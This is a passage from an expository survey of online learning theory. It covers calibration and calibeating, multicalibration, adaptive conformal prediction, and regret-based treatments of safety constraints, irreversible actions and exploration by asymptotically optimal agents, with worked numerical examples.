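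A good average score doesn't ensure this. Suppose it rains on 500 of 1,000 days, and a forecaster that always announces 0% or 100% is right on 80% of rainy days and 80% of dry days. Its average squared error is 0.2, better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. A user who bets each day wins 0.9 or loses 0.1 by betting on rain, and wins 0.1 or loses 0.9 by betting on dry weather. Following the forecasts earns 300, but betting on rain every day earns 400. The forecasts do worse for this user because the forecaster expresses complete certainty even when it is wrong.

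Kleinberg and colleagues give a forecaster whose expected U-calibration error is of order √T, the best possible rate even for a single known user. With K possible outcomes instead of two, their bound is of order K√T, while the existing bound for calibration error is of order T^(K/(K+1)). For ten outcomes and a million rounds, these bounds are about 10,000 and 285,000, ignoring constants. The guarantee for several outcomes is slightly weaker because it limits each user's expected regret instead of the expected regret of whichever user ends up with the most.

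*Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) improves the result for smooth losses, such as squared error. Its forecaster has regret of about √T for every bounded loss that rewards honest forecasts, but only of order log T if the loss is also smooth.

U-calibrated forecasts may not match observed frequencies. A forecaster that gives a 25% chance of rain on every dry day and 75% on every rainy day has no U-calibration error, because every user does at least as well with its forecasts as with a constant 50%. But a user who needs to be 90% sure of rain before acting would never act, even though it rains every time the forecast is 75%.

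### Passing the test without knowing anything

Calibrated forecasts can be almost useless. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of weather that alternates between rainy and dry days. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day is as well calibrated as one who predicts each day perfectly. A calibrated constant forecast can also be too low for one group and too high for another, for example if it rains on 80% of days on the coast and 20% inland.

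A forecaster can pass the calibration test without understanding the weather. The coin flip between 40% and 60% used only past forecasts and outcomes, and the Foster–Vohra theorem guarantees success for any sequence of weather. A good calibration record is therefore poor evidence of expertise. Rewarding forecasters for calibration alone may even make their forecasts worse, since an expert who knows it will rain can sometimes improve their record by announcing 50%.

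Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. It is the sum of two parts. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. The refinement score is the average variance of the weather among days with the same forecast, so it is low if the forecaster sorts rainy and dry days into different groups. In alternating weather, the scores are:

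| Forecasts (rainy days, dry days) | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75%, 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster in the last row is miscalibrated but has a much better Brier score than the one that always announces 50%. It separates the days perfectly by outcome and errs only in the probabilities it assigns to them.

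### Calibeating

One can correct the expert's forecasts without losing the knowledge in them. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating", meaning that the corrected forecasts beat the expert's Brier score by the expert's calibration score. Their method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on all previous days when the expert made the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the expert's 70% days so far, the corrected forecast is 40%.

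The guarantee holds for any weather and any expert, even if an adversary controls both. Within each group of days, the method forecasts the average of that group's past outcomes, so its regret grows only logarithmically. If the expert uses B different forecasts over T days, the Brier score of the corrected forecasts exceeds the expert's refinement score by at most B(ln T + 1)/T. With 11 forecasts (0%, 10%, ..., 100%) and 10,000 days, the bound is about 0.011.

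The corrected forecasts may be miscalibrated, but Foster and Hart prove that a randomised version can be calibrated and still calibeat the expert. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibeating is equivalent to minimising regret, in the sense that the best guarantees for the two problems match. For yes/no outcomes, it also gives the first calibrated forecaster that calibeats at the optimal rate, with a total excess of order log T.

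Calibeating can't add information that the expert's forecasts lack. If the expert announces 50% every day while rainy and dry days alternate, the corrected forecasts stay close to 50%. The method also corrects each forecast using all past days with the same forecast, however long ago they were. If it rains on all of the expert's 70% days for ten years and on none of them for the next ten, the refinement score for those days is 0.25, and the guarantee is no better than for a constant forecast of 50%.

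## Can error rates be guaranteed for every group and for prediction sets?

A forecaster can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about every group, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a hospital forecasts each patient's chance of needing intensive care. The table shows how many patients went on to need it:

| Forecast | Younger patients | Older patients | All patients |
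|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 of 300 (10%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| 50% | 60 of 200 (30%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

The overall calibration error is zero. Among younger patients, however, the forecasts implied 60 and 100 cases, but only 30 and 60 occurred, so the error within that group is 30 + 40 = 70. The error is also 70 among older patients, for whom the forecasts were too low. A doctor who reserves beds for patients with a forecast risk of at least 25% would leave out 300 older patients whose actual risk was 30%.

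Online multicalibration requires a small error within every group on a list G. The forecaster sees which groups a case belongs to before it makes its forecast. Let n(g, p) be the number of rounds in which the case belonged to group g and the forecast was p, and let m(g, p) be the number of those rounds in which the event happened. Then

Multicalibration error = max over g in G of Σ over p of |m(g, p) − p · n(g, p)|.

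A separate calibrated forecaster for each group is enough only when the groups don't overlap. A patient can be older, diabetic and a smoker, and Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) point out in *Online Multivalid Learning* that separate forecasters may give that patient contradictory predictions. A separate forecaster for each combination of groups avoids contradictions, but 20 groups can form more than a million combinations, most with very few patients.

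### Forecasts that no outcome can exploit

Gupta and colleagues use a single forecaster that keeps track of its bias. It divides the possible forecasts into n buckets, such as 30–40% and 40–50%. For each group g and bucket i it keeps a running total V(g, i), the number of events minus the sum of the forecasts. A positive total means that the forecasts have been too low. In each round, the forecaster does the following:

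1. For each bucket i, it adds up e^(ηV(g, i)) − e^(−ηV(g, i)) over all groups g that contain the new case. The result is the bucket's score, which is positive if forecasts in that bucket have mostly been too low for such cases.
2. If every score is positive, it forecasts 100%. If every score is negative, it forecasts 0%.
3. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring buckets whose scores don't have the same sign. It chooses at random between a forecast just below their boundary and one exactly on it, with probabilities that make the average score zero.
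4. It sees the outcome and updates the totals.

For example, suppose the score is 6 for the 30–40% bucket and −2 for the 40–50% bucket. The forecaster announces 39.99% with probability ¼ and 40% with probability ¾, because ¼ × 6 − ¾ × 2 = 0. The two forecasts are almost equal, but they count towards different buckets. If the patient needs intensive care, the total rises by about 0.6 in whichever bucket the forecaster chose, which increases the bias in the lower bucket and reduces it in the upper one. If the patient doesn't need it, the total falls by about 0.4, with the opposite effects. Weighted by the scores, the expected effects cancel in both cases.

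The proof resembles the one for Hedge. Let L be the sum of e^(ηV) + e^(−ηV) over all groups and buckets, which starts at 2|G|n. Because the main effects cancel, each round multiplies L by at most about 1 + 2η² in expectation. After T rounds L is therefore at most 2|G|n · e^(2η²T), while the largest total alone contributes at least e^(η|V|). Taking logarithms and choosing the best η gives

expected largest |V| ≤ 2√(2T ln(2|G|n)).

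For a million rounds, 100 groups and 100 buckets, this is about 8,900. Doubling the number of groups raises it by only about 3% but doubles the computing time in the worst case.

### Why the best rate is T^(2/3)

The figure of 8,900 applies to one bucket, while multicalibration error sums the errors across all buckets. With n buckets, that sum can be of order n√T, and treating all forecasts in a bucket as one value adds an error of up to T/n. The two terms are equal when n is T^(1/4), which gives a total of order T^(3/4), or about 31,600 for a million rounds (ignoring constants and logarithmic factors).

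In *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, Noarov and colleagues (2023) improved this to T^(2/3), or about 10,000. They treat every combination of a group, a forecast value and a direction of error as an expert, and use a weighting method whose regret against each expert depends on how often its combination occurs. A forecast value used k times then has a bias of order √k instead of √T. As in Hart's proof, balancing the total of these biases against the rounding error gives T^(2/3).

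Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla (2025), in *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ1-Multicalibration*, reach the same rate with one gradient-based learner per group and an experts algorithm that gives more weight to groups with larger errors. Both methods must go through the whole list of groups. For families of groups too large to list, Ghuge and colleagues offer a version that makes one call per round to an optimisation oracle. Its error is of order T^(3/4), and the cases must be known in advance or sufficiently different from each other.

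*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (Collina, Lu, Noarov and Roth, January 2026) proved that no forecaster can guarantee multicalibration error below the order of T^(2/3), even with only three groups. In the proof, an adversary tells the forecaster the true probability x in every round, cycling through about T^(1/3) values between 25% and 75%. A forecaster that always announces x uses each value about T^(2/3) times, so chance causes a gap of about T^(1/3) per value and T^(2/3) in total.

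To stop the forecaster from making these gaps cancel, as it sometimes can in plain calibration, Collina and colleagues sort the rounds into three groups:

- the forecast is too high by at least a margin of order T^(−1/3);
- the forecast is too low by at least that margin;
- the forecast is within the margin of x.

Forecasts that miss in the same direction can't offset each other. So if a fixed share of the T forecasts miss x by the margin, the error is of order T × T^(−1/3) = T^(2/3). If nearly all forecasts are close to x, the error from chance is also of order T^(2/3).

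Multicalibration is therefore provably harder than plain calibration, for which Dagan and colleagues proved an upper bound with a slightly smaller exponent. The proof that it is harder uses groups that depend on the forecast as well as on the case. With a fixed number of groups that depend only on the case, such as age groups, running a separate plain forecaster for each combination of groups achieves the same rate as plain calibration. But Collina and colleagues show that even with such groups, the rate is again T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, once the number of groups grows like the cube of log T.

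### Easy sequences and many outcomes

The lower bound applies to the worst sequence. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives a forecaster that does better on easier ones. It starts with a single forecast of 50%, the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 1. It splits an interval of width w in half after using it about L/w² times, where L is a logarithmic factor, because the possible rounding error is then as large as the error from luck. With a million rounds and no groups, L is about 15, so the whole interval splits after about 15 rounds and an interval of width 1/16 splits after about 3,800 uses.

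If the chance of the event never changes, the forecaster mostly uses intervals near that chance, and the other intervals stay coarse. Without groups, its calibration error is then of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If the sequence consists of J stretches and the chance is constant within each, the error is of order √(JT), again up to logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues' adaptive forecaster has similar guarantees for calibration without groups. Huang and colleagues' method also handles groups, and the chance may change in every round if it follows a simple rule that the groups can express, such as a higher risk above a certain age. On the worst sequences, the error is still of order T^(2/3).

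The problem is much harder when there are many possible outcomes. A forecast for n outcomes is a list of n probabilities, and calibration has to hold for each complete list. In *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026), the worst-case error per round is of order (n/T)^(1/(n + 1)), up to logarithmic factors. For ten outcomes, reaching an error of 0.1 per round takes about a trillion rounds, ignoring constants. The worst-case guarantee is useless for predicting the next word in a text, where there are tens of thousands of possible outcomes.

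The rate improves greatly when the true probabilities have a simple structure. If they are always a mixture of two fixed lists and only the proportions change, the error per round is of order (n/T)^(1/3), and the ten-outcome forecaster needs only about 10,000 rounds. The forecaster achieves this without being given the two lists or any information that the probabilities have this structure.

### Adaptive conformal inference

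A forecaster can give a prediction set instead of a probability, such as "between 20% and 60% of the wind farm's capacity". The forecaster is usually required to meet a target for coverage, the fraction of rounds in which the set contains the true outcome. A typical target is 90%.

Conformal prediction is a standard way to add prediction sets to any model. A simple version takes the sizes of the model's last 1,000 errors and uses the 901st smallest as the margin on both sides of the next forecast. If every ordering of the data is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability, the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 errors, so the margin has at least a 90% chance of being large enough. This argument fails if the data change over time.

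Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the margin after every round instead. Let α be the target miss rate. In round t the learner chooses a margin that would have covered a fraction 1 − αₜ of past errors. Then it updates

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009 and widens later sets, while a hit raises it by 0.001. If αₜ falls below 0, the learner outputs the set of all possible outcomes. If αₜ rises above 1, it outputs the empty set.

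The coverage proof has two steps. The first shows that αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update changes αₜ by less than γ. When αₜ is below 0, the prediction set contains everything, so the learner can't miss and αₜ rises. When αₜ is above 1, the set is empty, so the learner always misses and αₜ falls.

Next, adding up all the updates gives

α_(T+1) = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses).

Since α_(T+1) lies between −γ and 1 + γ, rearranging yields

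|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

For α₁ = α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.91/100 = 0.0091, so the learner misses at least 909 times, compared with a target of 1,000. The upper limit is closer to the target. Because αₜ starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.01, the learner exceeds the target by at most 0.11/0.01 = 11 misses, for a total of at most 1,011.

This guarantee holds on every sequence, even if the adversary sees each set before it chooses the outcome. The learner doesn't need to randomise, because it can always predict the set of all outcomes.

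The misses can still come in a long run. If the model predicts perfectly for 901 rounds, αₜ climbs from 0.1 to just above 1. An adversary can then choose ever more extreme outcomes and cause 112 misses in a row before αₜ falls below 0. A larger step size shortens such runs but makes the sets' width less stable. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks. During the 2008 financial crisis, sets with a fixed α missed the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae far too often, while the adaptive sets' coverage over two-year windows differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain.

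### Wind farms and crowds

In *The Cost of Coverage*, Somers (2026) tested conformal methods on two British wind farms, one with 6 turbines and one with 14. Six models forecast output 30 minutes, 3 hours and 24 hours ahead, and each forecast included a range meant to contain 90% of outcomes. The table shows the 24-hour results at the smaller farm for LightGBM-QR, a model based on decision trees. The widths of the ranges are given as a share of the farm's capacity.

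| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own ranges | 83% | 0.38 |
| Conformal prediction, up to 1,000 recent errors | 90% | 0.41 |
| Adaptive conformal inference, γ = 0.01 | 90% | 0.45 |
| Adaptive conformal inference, γ = 0.05 | 90% | 0.71 |

Both adaptive versions reached the target, but the faster one's ranges were almost twice as wide as the model's own. For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, the same step size gave an average width of 0.23, compared with 0.20 for the model's own ranges. Delayed feedback is a likely reason for the difference. A miss in a day-ahead forecast is known only 48 half-hour periods later, so the method may keep widening its ranges long after they are wide enough.

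The update can't run without feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a learner that sees the true outcome only in rounds when it queries the outcome instead of making a prediction. The learner has to limit both its queries and its misses.

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, use a related method to steer a four-legged robot through crowds. The robot predicts where pedestrians will walk and adds a margin that it adjusts according to past prediction errors. It carries out a plan only if the plan keeps a required distance from everyone, including the margin. Otherwise it looks for a safe fallback manoeuvre, and brakes if it finds none. Guo and colleagues prove that the share of steps in which the robot gets too close to someone is at most

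δ + r + (share of steps with an undetected pedestrian) + (share of steps with no certified action).

Here δ is the target miss rate, and r shrinks only like 1/log T. The proof doesn't limit the last two terms, so the bound may be weak in a dense crowd, where safe manoeuvres are rare.

### Everything or nothing

The main objection to coverage guarantees is that a useless method can satisfy them. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a method as a baseline. For a target of 90%, the baseline outputs the set of all outcomes nine times, then the empty set once, and repeats. Its coverage after every ten rounds is exactly 90% on any data. By this measure it beats adaptive conformal inference, whose number of misses may differ from the target by 91.

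The coverage proof gives both methods the same guarantee because it doesn't depend on the quality of the model or the size of the sets. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025), researchers usually prove coverage but assess the size of the sets only in experiments.

Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, use regret to take the size of prediction sets into account. For a 90% target, the quantile loss is 0.9 for each unit by which a margin is too small and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too large. Suppose a margin of 1 is exactly enough in every round, and the largest possible margin is 10. The useless method then has a loss of 0.9 in every round, whether it uses a margin of 10 (0.1 × 9) or 0 (0.9 × 1). A constant margin of 1 has no loss, so the useless method's regret after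 10,000 rounds is 9,000.

Applying Gibbs and Candès's update directly to the margin gives online gradient descent on this loss. With a step size of 0.11, its regret in this example is at most 900 by Zinkevich's bound, and the argument from the coverage proof shows that its miss rate stays within 0.0091 of the target. Both guarantees are necessary because neither implies the other in general.

Low regret over the whole period still permits long runs of misses. Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore build on the method of Daniely and colleagues to achieve regret of about √k, up to logarithmic factors, on every stretch of k rounds. In experiments on time series and on images whose distribution changed, their method produced smaller sets than earlier methods and better coverage in short windows. Requiring 90% coverage on every stretch of ten rounds would not rule out the useless method. To do that,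 the guarantee for each stretch must also take the size of the sets into account.

A method can also achieve 95% coverage overall while missing every member of a group that makes up less than 5% of the population, as Gupta and colleagues note. They require the target coverage within each group, and also among each group's rounds with roughly the same prediction interval. The second condition excludes the useless method, because its coverage is 0% in the rounds when it outputs the empty set.

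For the wind farms, ordinary conformal prediction covered about 90% of day-ahead outcomes overall, but for several models it covered too few in high winds and too many in low winds. Somers calibrated separately for low, medium and high forecast wind speeds. Coverage in forecast high winds rose to between 87% and 92% for every model, and the ranges became 2–4% narrower on average. The energy outside the ranges in high winds fell by more than 40%.

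But the forecaster can only use groups it can identify in advance. In 16% of the periods with high winds, the weather forecast had predicted medium winds. Coverage in those periods was only about 55%, with or without separate calibration.

Making the groups ever smaller doesn't lead to a useful guarantee for each individual. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) considers methods that guarantee 90% coverage for every possible input, whatever distribution the data come from. If no single input has a positive probability and the outcome can be any real number, the prediction sets from such a method must have infinite expected length, even when the data are easy to predict. The method is therefore no more informative than one that outputs all real numbers 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise.

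## Which safety requirements can a regret bound express?

A coverage target limits how often a prediction set may miss, but many safety requirements are stricter than a limit on frequency. Suppose a controller sets the temperature of a chemical reactor once an hour. A hotter reactor produces more, but above a limit it spoils the product and, in the worst case, explodes. The controller runs Hedge with 100 rules for 10,000 hours, so its expected regret is at most 152. The table translates five requirements into losses.

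| Requirement | Loss in each round | What the regret bound guarantees, in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in at most 3% of rounds | 1 for a violation | Success if some rule violates the limit in at most 1.48% of rounds |
| At most 200 violations in total | 1 for a violation | Success if some rule has at most 48 violations |
| Output no worse than under a trusted baseline | Lost output, from 0 to 1 | A shortfall of at most 152, if the baseline is one of the rules |
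| Total harm of at most H | Harm, from 0 to M | Success if some rule's total harm is at most H − 152M |
| An explosion never happens | M for an explosion | At most 152 more explosions than under the safest rule |

No choice of M makes the last guarantee useful, because the regret bound rises in proportion to M and so still allows 152 explosions. Even if the learner knows that one of the rules never causes an explosion, Freund and Schapire's bound for a perfect expert allows 4.6 explosions.

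The table also treats explosions as events that can recur. A real explosion would destroy the reactor, and every rule would have the same loss from then on. The explosion would therefore add at most one round's loss to ordinary regret. Policy regret would include the later losses, but no learner can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary.

Shutting the reactor down trivially satisfies the first two requirements, so the loss must also include lost output. Say an hour of shutdown adds 0.1 to the loss and an hour in violation adds 1. Over 10,000 hours, a learner that runs the reactor hot and violates the limit in 5% of hours has a total loss of 500, while "always shut down" has a loss of 1,000. The learner's regret against this perfectly safe rule is −500, despite its 500 violations. Restricting the comparator class to safe rules therefore doesn't make the learner safe.

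### What early mistakes cost

Like a mistake bound, a regret bound doesn't limit when the errors happen, so all of the regret may come at the start. A learner that is wrong in the first 152 rounds and then matches a perfect rule satisfies the bound.

Hedge can behave much like this. If one of the 100 rules is perfect and the other 99 are always wrong, Hedge errs in about 65 of the first 76 rounds. It makes about 76 mistakes in total, nearly all of them in the first 150 rounds.

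The cost of these mistakes depends on the largest possible loss. If a mistake costs at most $100, a regret of 152 is $15,200. If it costs up to $10 million, the same regret is about $1.5 billion. Playing more rounds reduces the average regret, but slowly. If losses can reach M instead of 1, the learner needs M² times as many rounds for the same average regret. For M = 1,000, that is 10 billion rounds instead of 10,000, which would take more than a million years at one decision per hour.

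### Average risk and the chance of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum of losses with a product. Let rₜ be the chance that round t causes a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T rounds is then

Survival probability = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_T).

Since 1 − r is never more than e^(−r), the probability of survival is at most e^(−R), where R is the sum of the risks. The table shows four patterns of risk over 10,000 rounds.

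| Risk in round t | Sum of risks | Average risk | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0152 | 152 | 0.0152 | Less than 1 in 10⁶⁶ |
| 1/(t + 1) | 8.8 | 0.0009 | 1 in 10,001 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.64 | 0.00006 | 50% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 99% |

In the second row, the sum of the risks grows like ln T, much more slowly than the √T of a typical regret bound. The average risk tends to zero, but the probability of a catastrophe still approaches 1 as the game gets longer.

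The probability of survival is also at least 1 − R, so a small total risk is enough for safety. Plaut and colleagues therefore require subconstant regret, and achieve it under certain conditions by letting the learner ask a mentor for help. They point out that earlier bounds for the geometric mean of payoffs only guarantee that the average chance of catastrophe per round approaches zero. A geometric mean of 99.9% per round gives a 0.005% probability of surviving 10,000 rounds.

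Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the results for log loss apply if the learner can see every rule's risk after each round. But for 100 rules, Bayesian mixing's regret bound of ln 100 guarantees only a 1% chance of survival, even if one of the rules is perfectly safe. A learner that picked one rule at random and always followed it would do equally well.

### Keeping a constraint in the long run

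Another approach keeps output and safety separate. In online learning with long-term constraints, each action x has a loss f(x) and a constraint value g(x), which should be at most zero. For the reactor, g(x) could be the number of degrees above the limit. The learner tries to keep both its regret and its total violation sublinear.

*Trading Regret for Efficiency* (Mahdavi, Jin and Yang, 2011) proves that for any fixed penalty on violations, there are losses for which online gradient descent has either linear regret or linear violation. For example, if each degree above the limit earns 2 and the penalty is 1, exceeding the limit still gains 1 per degree. The paper's algorithm instead adjusts the penalty weight according to past violations. Over T rounds, its regret is of order √T and its total violation is of order T^(3/4), or about 1,000 and 32,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants.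 A modified version has no total violation in the long run, but its regret rises to order T^(3/4).

These results assume that the constraint is fixed. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, give a game in which the adversary also influences the constraint. In terms of the reactor, the learner runs it hot or cool each day:

| Action | Mild day: reward, constraint value | Warm day: reward, constraint value |
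|---|---|---|
| Hot | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Cool | 0, −1 | −1, −1 |

The average constraint value must not exceed zero in the long run. The adversary sends warm days until the learner has run the reactor hot on at most three quarters of all days so far. This must happen eventually, because the constraint lets the learner run hot only half of the time if every day is warm. The adversary then sends an equal number of mild days and starts again.

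At the end of each cycle, half of all days have been mild, so running hot every day would have met the constraint and earned a reward of 1 per day. The learner has run cool on at least an eighth of the days, so its average reward is at most 7/8 and its regret is at least T/8.

Later work avoids this problem by comparing the learner only with actions that meet the constraint in every round, which rules out running hot every day. According to *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025), a 2024 algorithm by Sinha and Vaze keeps both regret and violation to the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors. The 2025 paper improves the guarantee for early rounds by limiting violation after t rounds to about √t. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) reduces total violation in two dimensions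 to the order of T^(1/3) while keeping regret at √T, which many researchers had believed to be impossible.

The word "violation" has several meanings in this literature. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, compares three measures:

- Terminal violation is the sum of all constraint values, or zero if the sum is negative.
- Budget violation is the largest sum over any stretch of consecutive rounds.
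- Hard violation is the sum of the positive values only.

If the constraint values alternate between −1 and +1 for a million rounds, terminal violation is 0, budget violation is 1 and hard violation is 500,000. Budget violation suits a battery, which can recharge after heavy use. It doesn't suit collisions, because avoiding a later collision doesn't undo an earlier one, as Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*.

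Noisy measurements make hard violation much more difficult to control. Suppose the reactor's thermometer is randomly 0.1 units too high or too low in each round. The learner would see the same readings if the thermometer were perfect and the safe limit moved up or down by 0.1. Staying 0.1 below the limit wastes output if the limit is fixed, but going any closer breaks it about half of the time if it moves. Aggarwal proves that in at least one of these cases, either regret or hard violation is at least T/30, or 333 after 10,000 rounds. Budget violation can still stay at the order of √(T log T), because the errors average out.

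### Exploring on a budget

A trusted baseline can limit harm while the learner is still learning. With full feedback, the learner can keep its regret against one default action constant with hardly any increase in its regret against the best action. This is harder under bandit feedback, because the learner has to try other actions to learn about them.

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. After every round, the learner's total reward must be at least 1 − α times what the default action would have earned, with α = 0.1 in this example. The learner's budget is the amount by which its total reward exceeds this minimum.

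Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round. The minimum then rises by 0.45 per round, so each round with the default adds 0.05 to the budget. One round with a new version that earns nothing reduces the budget by 0.45, which is the amount that nine rounds with the default add.

In practice, rewards are noisy and the learner doesn't know the average reward of each alternative. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows in each round:

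1. Calculate an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every action's average reward.
2. Select the action with the highest optimistic estimate.
3. Use the pessimistic estimates to calculate the budget that would remain after taking this action.
4. Take the action if that budget is not negative. Otherwise, take the default.

With K alternatives and a default reward of μ₀, the regret over T rounds is of order √(KT) + K/(αμ₀), up to logarithmic factors. For four alternatives, a million rounds and αμ₀ = 0.05, the two terms are 2,000 and 80, ignoring constants. A learner that first saves up enough budget for all its later exploration could have a regret of about 40,000. Wu and colleagues prove that the extra term K/(αμ₀) is unavoidable in the worst case. If an adversary sets the rewards of the alternatives, the extra term in their guarantee grows to order K/(αμ₀)², which is 1,600 in this example.

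The constraint limits total losses relative to the default, so a large failure is allowed after a long safe period. After 10,000 rounds with the default, the budget is 500, enough for 1,111 consecutive rounds with no revenue.

The method also depends on bounded losses and on slack, meaning that the default does better than the constraint requires. If α is zero, the default never adds to the budget. If a single trial can cause a loss of 1,000, the learner needs about 20,000 rounds with the default to build a large enough budget, and if the possible loss has no limit, no budget is large enough. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) identifies bounded violations and known slack as crucial assumptions behind most methods of this type.

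Known slack can also keep a learner within a constraint from the first round. In reinforcement learning, actions affect later states as well as current rewards. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that plays many separate episodes and must keep the expected cost of each below a limit τ. The learner starts with a policy whose cost c⁰ is known to be below τ. Once it has enough data, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those that meet the limit even under pessimistic cost estimates.

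With high probability, this learner never violates the constraint, and its regret over K episodes is of order √K/(τ − c⁰), ignoring other factors. Halving the slack τ − c⁰ doubles the regret bound. If the learner knows only that a safe policy exists, Liu and colleagues guarantee that total violation stays below a fixed number, however many episodes there are. Stradi and colleagues prove similar results for adversarial losses, though the costs must come from a fixed distribution.

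A learner with "zero violation" can still have accidents. If the limit is a 1% chance of a crash per episode, the learner can crash about 100 times in 10,000 episodes without ever violating the constraint. The limit can't be zero, because the starting policy's chance of a crash must be strictly below it.

### Why reinforcement learning assumes a way back

Every episode in these models starts over, so a crash in one has no effect on the next. This is realistic for a simulator or a board game, but not for a car on a real road.

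Without resets, the standard assumption is that the learner can return from any state. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how long this takes by the diameter D. For any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second in at most D steps on average. With S states and A actions, their algorithm has regret of order DS√(AT) over T steps, up to logarithmic factors. Every learner has regret of at least the order of √(DSAT) in some environment.

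The diameter matters because one exploratory action can lead to a bad state from which the learner may need about D steps to return. In the conference version of their paper, the three researchers write that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting regret bounds. With five states, four actions and a million steps, their bound is about 100,000 for a diameter of 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a diameter of 100 it is a million, which is useless because a learner can lose at most 1 per step, or a million in total.

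If a single state has no way out, the diameter is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that practical problems rarely satisfy the assumption that every state is reachable. A trusted baseline is also less helpful when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the baseline may not immediately rebuild the learner's budget, because the baseline's rewards depend on the state where the learner starts following it.

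### Heaven or hell

The simplest example of an irreversible choice has two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, the other to a reward of 0, and neither allows a return. The learner cannot tell which is which. Whatever strategy it uses, it picks the wrong door with probability at least one half in some arrangement of the doors, so its expected regret in that arrangement is at least T/2.

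Suppose the learner can also wait, which earns 0.5 per round. A learner that waits forever avoids hell but never finds out which door leads to heaven, and its regret is again T/2. No combination of waiting and guessing does better in both arrangements. But if waiting is the only comparator, the cautious learner's regret is zero. So the comparator class determines whether caution counts as a success or a failure.

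Liaw and Plaut describe a more extreme version, the "Heaven or Hell problem", with unlimited gains behind one door and unlimited losses behind the other. They conclude that any useful regret guarantee needs a further assumption, such as a safe fallback or a source of help.

When losses have no limit, one exploratory action can make expected regret infinite. For example, an untested action might cause harm of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected harm, so the total is infinite. Liaw and Plaut prove a general result of this kind for learners that always act in the first round.

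### Agents that must try everything

One response to the two-door example is to require a weaker guarantee than sublinear regret, such as asymptotic optimality. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward eventually approaches the best still possible from its current position. Past mistakes don't count under this standard. An agent that has fallen into a trap meets it, because no other policy could do better from inside the trap.

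Even this standard is dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. The paper assumes that future rewards in the agent's actual environment never converge to the maximum, and proves that, with probability 1, any given event then either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer bring about its destruction.

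The proof shows that the agent must try everything again and again:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action, such as jumping off a cliff, only n times, although it has endless further opportunities.
2. There is a possible environment that looks exactly the same up to that point, but in which the next attempt leads to maximal reward forever.
3. An agent that never makes that attempt is not asymptotically optimal in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. It must therefore keep trying.
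4. If every attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to zero.

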